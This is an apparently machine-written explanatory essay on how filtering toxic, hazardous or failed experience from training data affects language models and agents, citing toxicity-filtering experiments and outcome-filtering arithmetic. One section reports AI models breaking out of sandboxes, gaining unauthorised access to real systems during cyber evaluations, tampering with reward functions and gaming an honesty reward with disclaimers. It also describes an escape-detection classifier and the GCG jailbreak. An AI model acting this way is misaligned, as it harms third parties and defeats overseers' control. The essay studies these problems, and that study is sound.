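# What Agents Lose When Hazardous, Toxic or Failed Experience Is Filtered Out of Their Training

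## What is filtered out of training, and what filtering does to the data

Training-data filtering is the removal of selected items from the data used to train a machine-learning system. Developers of language models filter out abusive text, pornography and personal data, and developers of robots and software agents often discard recordings of failed attempts. The main aim is to keep the system from reproducing what the removed items show. However, a system that encountered no danger, abuse or failure in training may handle them badly in use. This risk matters most for agents, which are systems that observe, act and train on the results, such as robots, driving systems and language models that operate software tools.

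Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to screen a general agent's generated experience for hazards, train the agent on what remains and then put it in hazardous situations. The evidence comes from narrower settings, such as language-model pretraining, driving and robotics, and some of it applies to general agents better than the rest.

### How an agent learns from trajectories

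A trajectory is an ordered record of what an agent observed and did during one episode, and how the episode turned out. For a driving system, that means camera images, steering and braking, and whether the car reached its destination. For a coding agent, it means the task, the commands, the terminal output and whether the finished program passed its tests.

Developers use trajectories in two main ways. In behaviour cloning, they train the policy, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, to copy recorded actions, for example to turn the wheel as a recorded driver did when the camera showed the same image. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts for itself, a rule or a judge scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more probable and those in low-scoring episodes less probable. Behaviour cloning therefore trains the policy to copy a bad trajectory,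 while reinforcement learning can give that trajectory a low score and make its actions less probable.

Language-model agents are now often trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) details a recent example, the training of Beam, a large model for coding and other agent work. An earlier version of the model attempted a sample of tasks, and Reflection kept the trajectories that passed checks for correctness and quality and trained the new model to imitate them. Reflection then trained the model with reinforcement learning for four weeks, over more than 100 million further attempts.

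Trajectories can come from the real world, a hand-built simulator, or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts or generates what happens next, often given an action. The term "world model" is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that even a policy can count as containing an implicit one. Developers want world models because real environments, according to *False Prophets* (2026), are often expensive to set up, slow to reset, or unsafe to explore when an action cannot be undone.

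The world model starts from some situation, such as a terminal with a half-finished program in it. The policy issues a shell command, and the world model predicts the text the terminal would print, given the command and the terminal's history, without running anything on a real computer. The policy reads that text and issues its next command, and this repeats until the task ends. A judge then scores the outcome, and the training procedure updates the policy on this simulated experience. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists similar arrangements for machines that move, including Think2Drive, which trains a driving planner inside a world model, and SafeDreamer, which plans and learns in imagined trajectories while treating a safety cost as an explicit constraint.

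A policy that trains this way inherits the world model's mistakes. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that errors anywhere in the cycle can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Fresh data from the real world can correct some of them, but only if it includes the bad results. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent practises in the world model with few resources, then attempts the real task and uses the responses and rewards to improve both itself and the world model.

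A filter is a rule or classifier that scores training items and removes those past a threshold. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) surveys the usual methods, which are hand-written rules, trained classifiers and cut-offs on some numerical measure. Suppose a classifier scores every trajectory from 0 to 1 for how hazardous it looks, and the developer removes everything above 0.7. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches more of the real hazards but also removes more harmless episodes that resemble them, such as an emergency stop on an empty road.

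Several filters in a row multiply the effect. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language world model that predicts how terminals, browsers and other software will respond, the developers built a cleaning pipeline with separate stages for fetching, denoising, segmentation, alignment and quality scoring, and let through only the sequences that passed every stage. If each of five stages dropped a tenth of some unusual kind of sequence, 59% of that kind would be left. (This pipeline cleans the data from which the world model itself learns. Screening the experience that a world model generates for an agent would be a further step.)

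### What developers remove

The removed material falls into four kinds, which overlap but call for different classifiers.

Hazards are situations that can lead to serious or irreversible harm, such as two cars closing on each other, a robot arm moving towards a person, or a software agent with a command ready that would delete a company's records. A hazard that ends without harm is a near miss. Wang and colleagues, following earlier work, define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Most of an agent's own failures, such as writing a program that does not compile or dropping a sponge, endanger nobody. Distressing scenes show suffering, violence or loss, and some, such as a funeral, involve no hazard. A classifier built to catch upsetting material would also miss a hazard such as an open valve on a quiet control screen,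 because the image distresses no one.

Developers also remove data for different reasons, and the reason matters more than the kind of material. Content filtering removes items because of what they contain, whatever the outcome. Outcome filtering removes items because they ended badly, most often by keeping only successes. Reflection used both for Beam. It filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text, and it kept only correct, good-quality trajectories for the imitation phase. In reinforcement learning, however, when a judge found that an attempt had passed its tests by cheating, Reflection left the attempt in the data and set its correctness score to zero, so that it counted the same as a failed attempt of equal length.

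### Why they remove it

The most common reason for filtering is that a model may copy what it trains on. Next-word prediction and behaviour cloning both raise the probability of whatever the data shows, and neither has a built-in way to mark an example as one to avoid. Reinforcement learning can make this worse if an environment (a task, a place to act and a scoring rule) happens to reward bad conduct.

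Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested that last possibility. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, the company describes deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments that its own reviews had found open to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In simulated scenarios afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, and to attack simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to advise on building bioweapons when a grader would score that well. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved to that degree.

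That is good evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to behaviour far from the original tasks. It is weaker evidence about bad examples that earn no reward, since these environments rewarded the model for cheating. It also does not explain the incidents that prompted the post, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had suspected that flawed environments were partly to blame. In a later assessment, Anthropic looked for the origin of one fault involved, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue, and found no single root cause in training. The habit did not become more frequent over reinforcement learning runs, and adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

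Developers still act on the worry about copying, sometimes after the fact. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and to pile up disclaimers to score higher on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) removed everything it had learned in those days, good and bad.

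Developers may also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as how to culture a pathogen or turn a software flaw into a working attack. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and users look for phrasings that get round the refusal. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, a user can also train the refusal away. A model that never acquired the knowledge can reveal much less. The concern is greater for agents, because the trajectory of a successful break-in is a working procedure, command by command. Cybersecurity tasks also reward persistence, and Anthropic notes that its cyber evaluations, which run many thousands of times, create selection pressure towards creativity in working around obstacles. But defenders need much of the same knowledge, and an agent that doesn't know what an intrusion looks like will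 be poor at guarding against one. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, lists tailored detection of individual harms in its training text as future work.

A few writers add another reason, which is that bad training experience may harm the system itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes the case most directly, using a hypothetical AI called Emma, trained by a company called OpenMind. OpenMind would be expected to put Emma through social exclusion, desperation and bereavement in training, because it has to check that she will still behave well if she suffers in use. Suffering can be acceptable when it serves the sufferer, as with a runner in a race, or when it prevents a greater harm, as in medicine. Nearly all of Emma's suffering is avoidable and not primarily for her benefit, so much of it wrongs her. The argument applies only to systems that can suffer,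 and the paper stipulates that Emma can.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, asks for much less. He holds that sentience comes in degrees and that reinforcement learning in machines resembles reward and punishment learning in animal brains in ways that bear on wellbeing. He therefore thinks even the simple agents of his day deserved very small but nonzero ethical consideration. He cites Winsby (2013), who observed that training a network through negative updates might amount to inflicting pain on it. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Moret (2025) counts reinforcement learning among the welfare risks for AI systems because it may conflict with a system's own goals.

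These writers disagree about where the harm lies, and the choice of filter depends on the answer. If the harm lies in the scene, as with Emma's bereavement, the filter should remove distressing scenes. If it lies in the negative update, a penalty for dropping a sponge is harmful and watching a flood without penalty is not. A filter that screens trajectories between generation and training cannot spare the agent any harm in the scene, because the policy has already acted through the episode. Sparing the agent would mean not generating the episode.

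It is unclear how much weight any of this deserves. Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about many of the relevant questions in its writing on model welfare research. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, it recorded a pattern of "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content, and it responded by letting the model end some conversations. This evidence comes from exchanges with users, and Anthropic left open whether the model felt anything.

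### Anthropic's pause of higher-risk environments

The August post also describes a current, large-scale case of removal with a different reason, which is that the episodes themselves could do damage. The evaluations behind the incidents had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and in the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations, briefly stopped the internal ones too, and then paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for pre-release models for several weeks.

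During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier for escape attempts. In evaluations, when a model aggressively probes the sandbox, tries to get out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic deployed a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, with changes meant to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most reinforcement learning has since resumed, but some high-risk environments remain paused until someone reviews them by hand, and others until an improved classifier is ready.

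Anthropic's goal here was containment and monitoring, not keeping hazards out of the model's experience. It published no measurement of how the pause affected the model's abilities. These measures still change the data. An environment that stays shut produces no trajectories, which removes the danger but also whatever the model would have learned there about staying within bounds. A classifier that ends an episode at the first escape attempt removes less. The attempt may stay on record, but the rest of the episode never happens.

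An earlier episode shows how much such screening depends on people. In April 2026, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It put the flagged environments back only after repairing them, which preserved coverage (the range of situations and actions in the training data) that deletion would have lost. But human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

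### What removal does to the numbers

The reason for removing data matters, as an example with invented figures shows. If 50 of 1,000 close approaches between cars end in a crash, the true crash rate is 5%.

An outcome filter that removes all 50 crashes leaves 950 close approaches, every one of which ended well. A world model that fits this data will predict a crash rate of 0. A leakier filter that catches 40 of the 50 leaves 10 crashes in 960 approaches, or about 1%, so the danger looks five times smaller than it is. The general rule is short. If r is the true crash rate, c the share of crashes that the filter keeps and s the share of safe endings that it keeps, then

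observed rate = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·s).

With r = 0.05, c = 0.2 and s = 1, this gives 0.0104. When c and s are equal, the filter reduces the number of examples but does not change the rate. This is why filtering by outcome does a kind of harm that random filtering does not.

Adding more data does not correct this error. A million close approaches with the crashes removed still give a crash rate of 0, and the larger sample makes that estimate look more reliable. This is a form of survivorship bias, in which a model learns what follows danger only from cases that ended safely. Researchers have measured it in driving world models.

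A content filter that removes every close approach, crash or no crash, leaves the model with no data about close approaches. The model will still produce an answer when asked about one, but it has to extrapolate from ordinary traffic, where cars keep their distance and crashes are very rare. The answer may be just as wrong as it would be after outcome filtering. But because the situation is unlike anything in the training data, a system that checks for unfamiliar input has a chance to notice and slow down. Outcome filtering removes that chance, because it leaves close approaches in the data and makes them look safe.

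In practice, a content filter can act as an outcome filter. Suppose a developer removes distressing images from driving data, regardless of how each drive ended. Wreckage and injured people appear mostly in the trajectories that ended in a crash, and the classifier finds almost nothing to flag in the 950 safe endings, so the filter removes mostly crashes. Anyone who screens whole trajectories, endings included, runs this risk, and can check for it by comparing how often the filter removes the good and the bad endings of the same situation.

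A wrong risk estimate can change an agent's decision. Suppose a driving agent gains 1 unit of value by taking a tight gap in traffic and loses 50 if it crashes. At the true crash rate of 5%, the expected loss is 2.5, so the agent should wait. If it has learned a rate of 1%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and goes, even though its planning is sound.

Repeated rounds of generation and filtering compound the error. A world model that has learned the 1% rate might generate 950 safe approaches and 10 crashes. If the same filter again removes four crashes in five, 2 crashes remain in 952 approaches, or about 0.2%. Each round divides the odds of a crash by five. Adding unfiltered real crashes to the data would stop the decline.

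### Four abilities that can fail separately

Filtering out hazardous, toxic or failed experience may damage any of four abilities: recognizing that a text or situation is harmful or dangerous, predicting where it leads, avoiding it, and recovering from an error or disturbance.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. A driving agent trained only on safe endings may label close approaches perfectly and still expect every one to end well. Another may avoid danger without understanding it, by keeping such wide margins that it rarely comes near a crash, until another driver cuts in front of it. A careful driver who has never been in a skid may steer the wrong way in the first one. Language models show a similar gap. Wang and colleagues cite findings that toxicity filtering makes toxic output less likely but also weakens a model's ability to identify toxicity.

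Anthropic's assessment of its incidents shows that a model can recognise a real target and still attack it, though nothing in the assessment suggests that filtering was the cause. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly worked out that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was a legitimate target for the exercise and attacked it. When the investigators replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

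Recovery is the easiest of the four to lose by accident, because learning it requires examples that begin after something has gone wrong, and both kinds of filter tend to remove those. Reflection deliberately kept some in Beam's safety training. These conversations contain harmful material in earlier turns, but Reflection trained Beam only on the last turn, in which it refuses to go further.

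## Recognising toxic text after toxicity filtering

The finding that toxicity filtering weakens a model's ability to identify toxicity comes mainly from one large set of experiments. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They varied only the text used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some models trained on older or newer text, some without a particular source such as books, and some on text filtered for toxicity or quality.

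Researchers measured how often the filtered models write toxic text and how well those models distinguish it from harmless text. A language model used to moderate comments must be able to recognise toxicity.

### Five cut-offs and an inverse filter

The researchers used two public collections. C4 is a snapshot of English web pages from 2019, and the Pile mixes web pages with books, code, research papers, court filings and other sources. They scored every document with the Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw developed and trained on comments from online forums. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to find the text profane, insulting, threatening or hateful towards a group.

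They then removed every document that scored above a cut-off, testing five cut-offs from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 that scored lowest for toxicity, and a word-list filter, which removed any document containing a word from a public list of obscenities.

After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model separately for each test by training it further on a small set of labelled examples. Social Bias Frames tests for offensive stereotypes that a text implies. ToxiGen tests for subtle toxicity towards minority groups. DynaHate is a hate-speech collection made in rounds of adversarial examples, of which they used the third and fourth. The scores for C4 are below. A score of 84.2 means that the model rates a toxic text above a harmless one 84.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

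| Filter on C4 | Text left | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Average change in identification | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic text removed) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0 |
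| Above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The strictest filter cut toxic output by about half, but each stricter cut-off also lowered the average identification score. Even the strictest filter lowered the score by less than 2 points on Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen. On the fourth round of DynaHate, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, so the model rated the wrong text higher about 24 times in 100 instead of 16. A model may need more experience of abuse to catch examples designed to be hard, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because ToxiGen's examples are also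 subtle and the score there barely changed.

The word list was a poor bargain. It cost as much identification as the 0.5 cut-off and reduced toxic output by less.

The pattern was the same on the Pile, but the losses were smaller, from 0.5% at the most lenient cut-off to 2.7% at the strictest, which left 60% of the text.

Filtering also made the models somewhat worse at general question answering. Longpre and colleagues tested them on more than two dozen sets of questions, on subjects from biomedicine to common sense. Models trained on the 61% of C4 left after filtering scored 2.7% lower on average than models trained on all of it, while models trained with the inverse filter scored 1.7% higher. They concluded that pretraining should preserve a model's ability to identify toxicity, and that developers should curb toxic output afterwards by other means.

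### Other explanations for the loss

Filtering out toxic text also shrinks the training collection, and training on less text usually makes a worse model. Longpre and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for the question-answering losses. Every model trained for 88,064 steps, or roughly 185 billion tokens (word fragments), so a model with a smaller collection repeated the same text more often and saw less variety.

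Other results in the same paper suggest that lost variety is not the main cause. The quality filter, which keeps text resembling Wikipedia and books, removed 54% of C4 at its strictest setting, more than any of the toxicity filters did, yet identification rose by 1.8%. The researchers also dropped one source at a time from the Pile, and the size of the source did not predict the loss. Removing code, which makes up 19% of the collection, raised identification by 0.2%, while removing books, which make up 7%, lowered it by 1.3%. Books and web pages hold the most text that the Perspective API scores as toxic.

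Filtering may also weaken the model in general, with recognition suffering along with everything else, and this is harder to rule out. At the 0.5 cut-off, identification fell by 1.8% and question answering by 2.0%. Identification fell clearly further than question answering only at 0.3, by 5.2% against 2.7%. The two percentages come from different kinds of score, so the comparison is rough. The inverse filter leaves the same doubt, because it improved both abilities by similar amounts. Perhaps the least toxic 8% of C4, which it removed, was simply poor training text.

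An earlier experiment separates the two effects better. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with much stricter cut-offs, the strictest of which (0.05) left only 22% of the documents. They then measured each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, on held-out pages. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic ones.

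They also trained a smaller model, about a third of the size, on unfiltered C4. On the least toxic pages, the small model did slightly worse than the large filtered one, with a loss of 2.55 against 2.47. On the most toxic pages it did much better, with a loss of 2.91 against 3.52. A general drop in quality from filtering therefore can't fully explain the large model's higher loss on toxic pages.

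That comparison is about prediction, and Welbl and colleagues have more limited evidence on recognition. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from each model's internal activations. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one.

Chance could still explain some of the differences in the 2023 results, because Longpre and colleagues ran each configuration only once, as every run was expensive. Their paper gives two sets of identification scores for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. On Social Bias Frames the two scores are 91.2 and 93.1, a gap of 1.9 points, which is larger than most of the single-test losses in the table. The averages over all four tests are steadier, differing by about 0.1 point between the two unfiltered sets.

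The order of the results is also hard to explain by chance. On both collections, the unfiltered model and the five filtered ones rank exactly by how strictly their data was filtered. If filtering had no effect, six models would fall into that order about once in 720 tries. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly certain, but its size is much less certain, except for the steep drop at the strictest cut-off on C4.

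### Why a rare concept is harder to detect

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why exposure to toxic text should help, and reports an experiment in which the amount of clean text stays the same. The explanation starts from how a network stores what it has learned. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature of the text, such as being in French or being insulting, as a direction in the space of these lists.

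A network has far more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features must have overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If the direction for insults overlaps heavily with the direction for sports reporting, a detector that uses the insult direction will also respond to match reports, and pushing activations away from insults will also push them away from sport.

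Li and colleagues define a measure of how badly a feature shares, which they call entanglement. Each feature i gets a direction v_i, an arrow of length 1. Its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

The product v_i · v_j is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The measure takes the absolute value because arrows pointing in opposite directions are not independent either. In that case, a detector for one feature also detects the absence of the other.

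For example, three features in a two-dimensional space each have an entanglement of 0.5 if they are spread as evenly as possible. If two are close together and the third is far from both, the third is easy to pick out but the other two are harder. In general, N features in M dimensions cannot all have an entanglement below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

To find out which features get space in a model's activations, the researchers trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models, whose activations had only four dimensions. Its training data came from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way and could produce four distinct sequences. This gave 12 features for 4 dimensions, so by the formula their average entanglement could not be lower than 0.43.

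They then varied how much data one of the generators supplied, and trained the network on each mixture ten times, from different random starting points. Features from the two well-supplied generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the scarce generator were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards the others' level as that generator supplied more data.

Even an overlap of 0.8 is large, because pushing the activations one unit along such a feature's direction also pushes them 0.8 of a unit along its nearest neighbour's. A toxicity filter makes toxicity rare in the training data, like the scarce generator. On this account, a filtered model's toxicity direction should overlap with the directions of more common features, which would make it harder to read and adjust.

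### Adding 4chan text to a clean collection

To test the idea on a real language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice to reduce the effect of chance.

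They then gave the models four worked examples in the prompt and asked whether passages from ToxiGen were toxic, yes or no. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan text rose. This fills a gap in the 2023 evidence, because Longpre and colleagues had trained every model on labelled toxic text for thousands of steps before testing it.

General ability barely changed with the share of 4chan text in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% when it made up 20% of the training data and 31.4% when it made up 25%. Guessing scores 25%, so all of these models were weak.

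The researchers next examined the models' internal activations. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that each combine information from different parts of the text. For each head, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish toxic passages from harmless ones using only that head's activations. They used 8,960 ToxiGen passages and held back a fifth to measure accuracy.

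The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, and the steering method that the researchers tried next uses only the best heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items nearest to each model's toxicity direction, they counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The probes measure how well toxicity can be detected from a model's activations, not how entangled it is, so for a real language model the entanglement explanation remains an inference from the toy network.

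Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without further training. The researchers took the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity as the model wrote, using weak, medium or strong steering. The results for the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan text are below. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 using the Perspective API. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. A higher loss means steering has made the model worse at predicting text in general.

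| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength. But strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare the two at similar loss than at the same steering strength. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model gave less toxicity than strong steering of the clean one, at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model was less toxic under light steering (20.1 against 24.8), but at a loss of about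 2.85 the two were almost level, with 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one. How much easier the 4chan model is to control therefore depends on the test.

With steering, the model's output became less toxic as the share of 4chan text in its training data rose to 10%. Beyond that it became more toxic again, though still less than the clean model's. This is probably because the model's tendency to write toxic text eventually grows faster than its toxicity direction improves. Li and colleagues don't claim 10% is the right proportion elsewhere, and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

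Ordinary training methods produced a curve similar to the one from steering. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 with 10% 4chan text, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good answers only, produced the same pattern, but toxicity changed by less than two points.

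GCG is an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful answers. Without steering, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether or not the model was trained on 4chan text. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that chance alone could produce.

This evidence supports the limited claim that some exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to detect and to suppress later. The claim may not hold for other kinds of harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied the removal of text related to biological weapons, speculates that bad data helps only with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge. Exposure also makes the raw model write more toxic text. Loss masking, which leaves text in the model's input without training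 the model to produce it, is one attempt to avoid this.

### What toxicity filters remove by mistake

The filters in these experiments also remove some neutral text, which the Perspective API mislabels as toxic. These errors are systematic, because words for minority groups often appear in abuse and classifiers tend to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues found that an unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors about equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but after filtering, its loss rose more for sentences about women. The unfiltered model performed best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering hurt its performance on that text more than on text about any other ethnic group they tested. African-American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. The unfiltered model already handled tweets in that dialect worse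 than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. They describe this as consistent with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, a paper by Xu, Pathak and colleagues from the same year.

People also judged what the filtered models wrote. After strong filtering, or a combination of measures against toxicity, most of the passages that the Perspective API still scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Filtering even harder with the same classifier might therefore remove mostly harmless text.

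A filter can remove many texts while raising a model's loss only slightly. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter on a model's output. If the filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, no text becomes less likely than ε times its old probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most (1/n) · ln(1/ε). For example, a filter that blocked 99 of every 100 texts about women would raise the loss on a 500-token text by less than 0.01. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to filters on training data, so a small gap in loss is poor evidence that a filter affects groups equally.

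*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering strategies, cites an analysis of C4 that associated filtering with fewer terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited filters directly by running four of them over sentences from a 2024 web crawl: a list of slurs, the list of sexual words used to make C4, and two trained classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT.

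Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, compared with 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while Dolma flagged 8.1% of the same sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, so the difference probably comes from the words on the list. The slur list flagged a slightly smaller share of mentions of transgender people than of cisgender people. All of these rates cover only sentences that some filter had flagged, so they don't measure what share of all sentences about a group a developer would lose.

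Filters also flag practical information. Dolma's filter flagged a sentence about scraping off a little rough skin to see the tiny blood clots inside a wart. An annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, agreed on 85% of their annotations, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The share is probably lower for flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

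Filters also miss harmful text. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or as harmful in how they represented people. Some of those will be false alarms too, since the students would have kept 91.3% of what such safety models flagged.

Over-removal may partly explain why filtered models recognise toxicity less well. To tell an insult about gay people from an ordinary sentence about them, a model needs experience of both, and a filter that reacts to the word "gay" removes both. Stranisci and colleagues did not train any models, and neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues separated the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of losing harmless text that resembles it. A test would need two filters that remove the same amount of toxic text, only one of which also removes the harmless text.

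### Larger models and agents

The models in all these experiments are much smaller than those companies deploy in 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated either the 2023 or the 2025 experiment at a larger scale. The nearest evidence concerns quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text with models trained on filtered versions, some of which kept as little as 13% of it. The unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than every filtered version, and it caught up earlier with larger models. If toxicity filters behave the same way, the harm they do would grow with model size. But those experiments measured general performance, and quality filters and toxicity filters remove different text.

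A large model may still learn to recognise toxicity from the text that a filter misses, if the absolute amount of toxic text matters. If its proportion matters instead, a large model will have the same trouble as a small one. Li and colleagues' results can't show which matters, because they added 4chan text to a fixed amount of C4, so the amount and the proportion rose together. About 0.6% of the documents in C4 score 0.5 or more for toxicity, even though C4 had already been filtered with a word list. In a collection of a trillion tokens, the same share would be about 6 billion tokens, slightly more than the largest amount of 4chan text that Li and colleagues used.

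The explanation probably applies to agents better than the numbers do. Any network that must fit many features into limited space could give a rare one a poor direction, including a driving policy or a world model that seldom trains on near misses. Nobody seems to have measured entanglement for hazards. Detecting a hazard also differs from detecting an insult, because a reader can usually find an insult in the words themselves, while the danger in a situation often lies in what would happen next. For example, a command that deletes a test folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a company's records.

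The timing of the filtering also matters. The models in these experiments were pretrained without the removed text. A language-model agent whose developer screens only its trajectories has already trained on much ordinary writing about fires, burglaries and lost data, so it would probably still recognise a description of a hazard. A robot policy that learns from scratch on screened trajectories has no such writing in its training data.

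In either case, a developer could keep the removed episodes and use them as labelled examples to teach the agent, or a separate detector, to recognise danger. For text, this only partly makes up for the filtering. Longpre and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps on labelled examples, and the most heavily filtered C4 model still scored 8.6 points lower than the unfiltered one on the fourth round of DynaHate.

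## Refusing harmful requests on topics removed from pretraining

Toxicity filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse, and filtering out dangerous subjects may likewise make it worse at recognising dangerous requests. Suppose a developer removes text about engineering viruses from the pretraining data and then trains the model to refuse requests on that subject. A model that has read nothing about viruses may struggle to tell those requests from harmless ones, so it might try to answer a dangerous question or refuse to explain a flu vaccine. Wu's 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning* sets out the intuition that it is better to teach the model the dangerous material and then teach it how to respond.

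The most direct test of this worry found that one kind of filtering made refusal easier to teach.

### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

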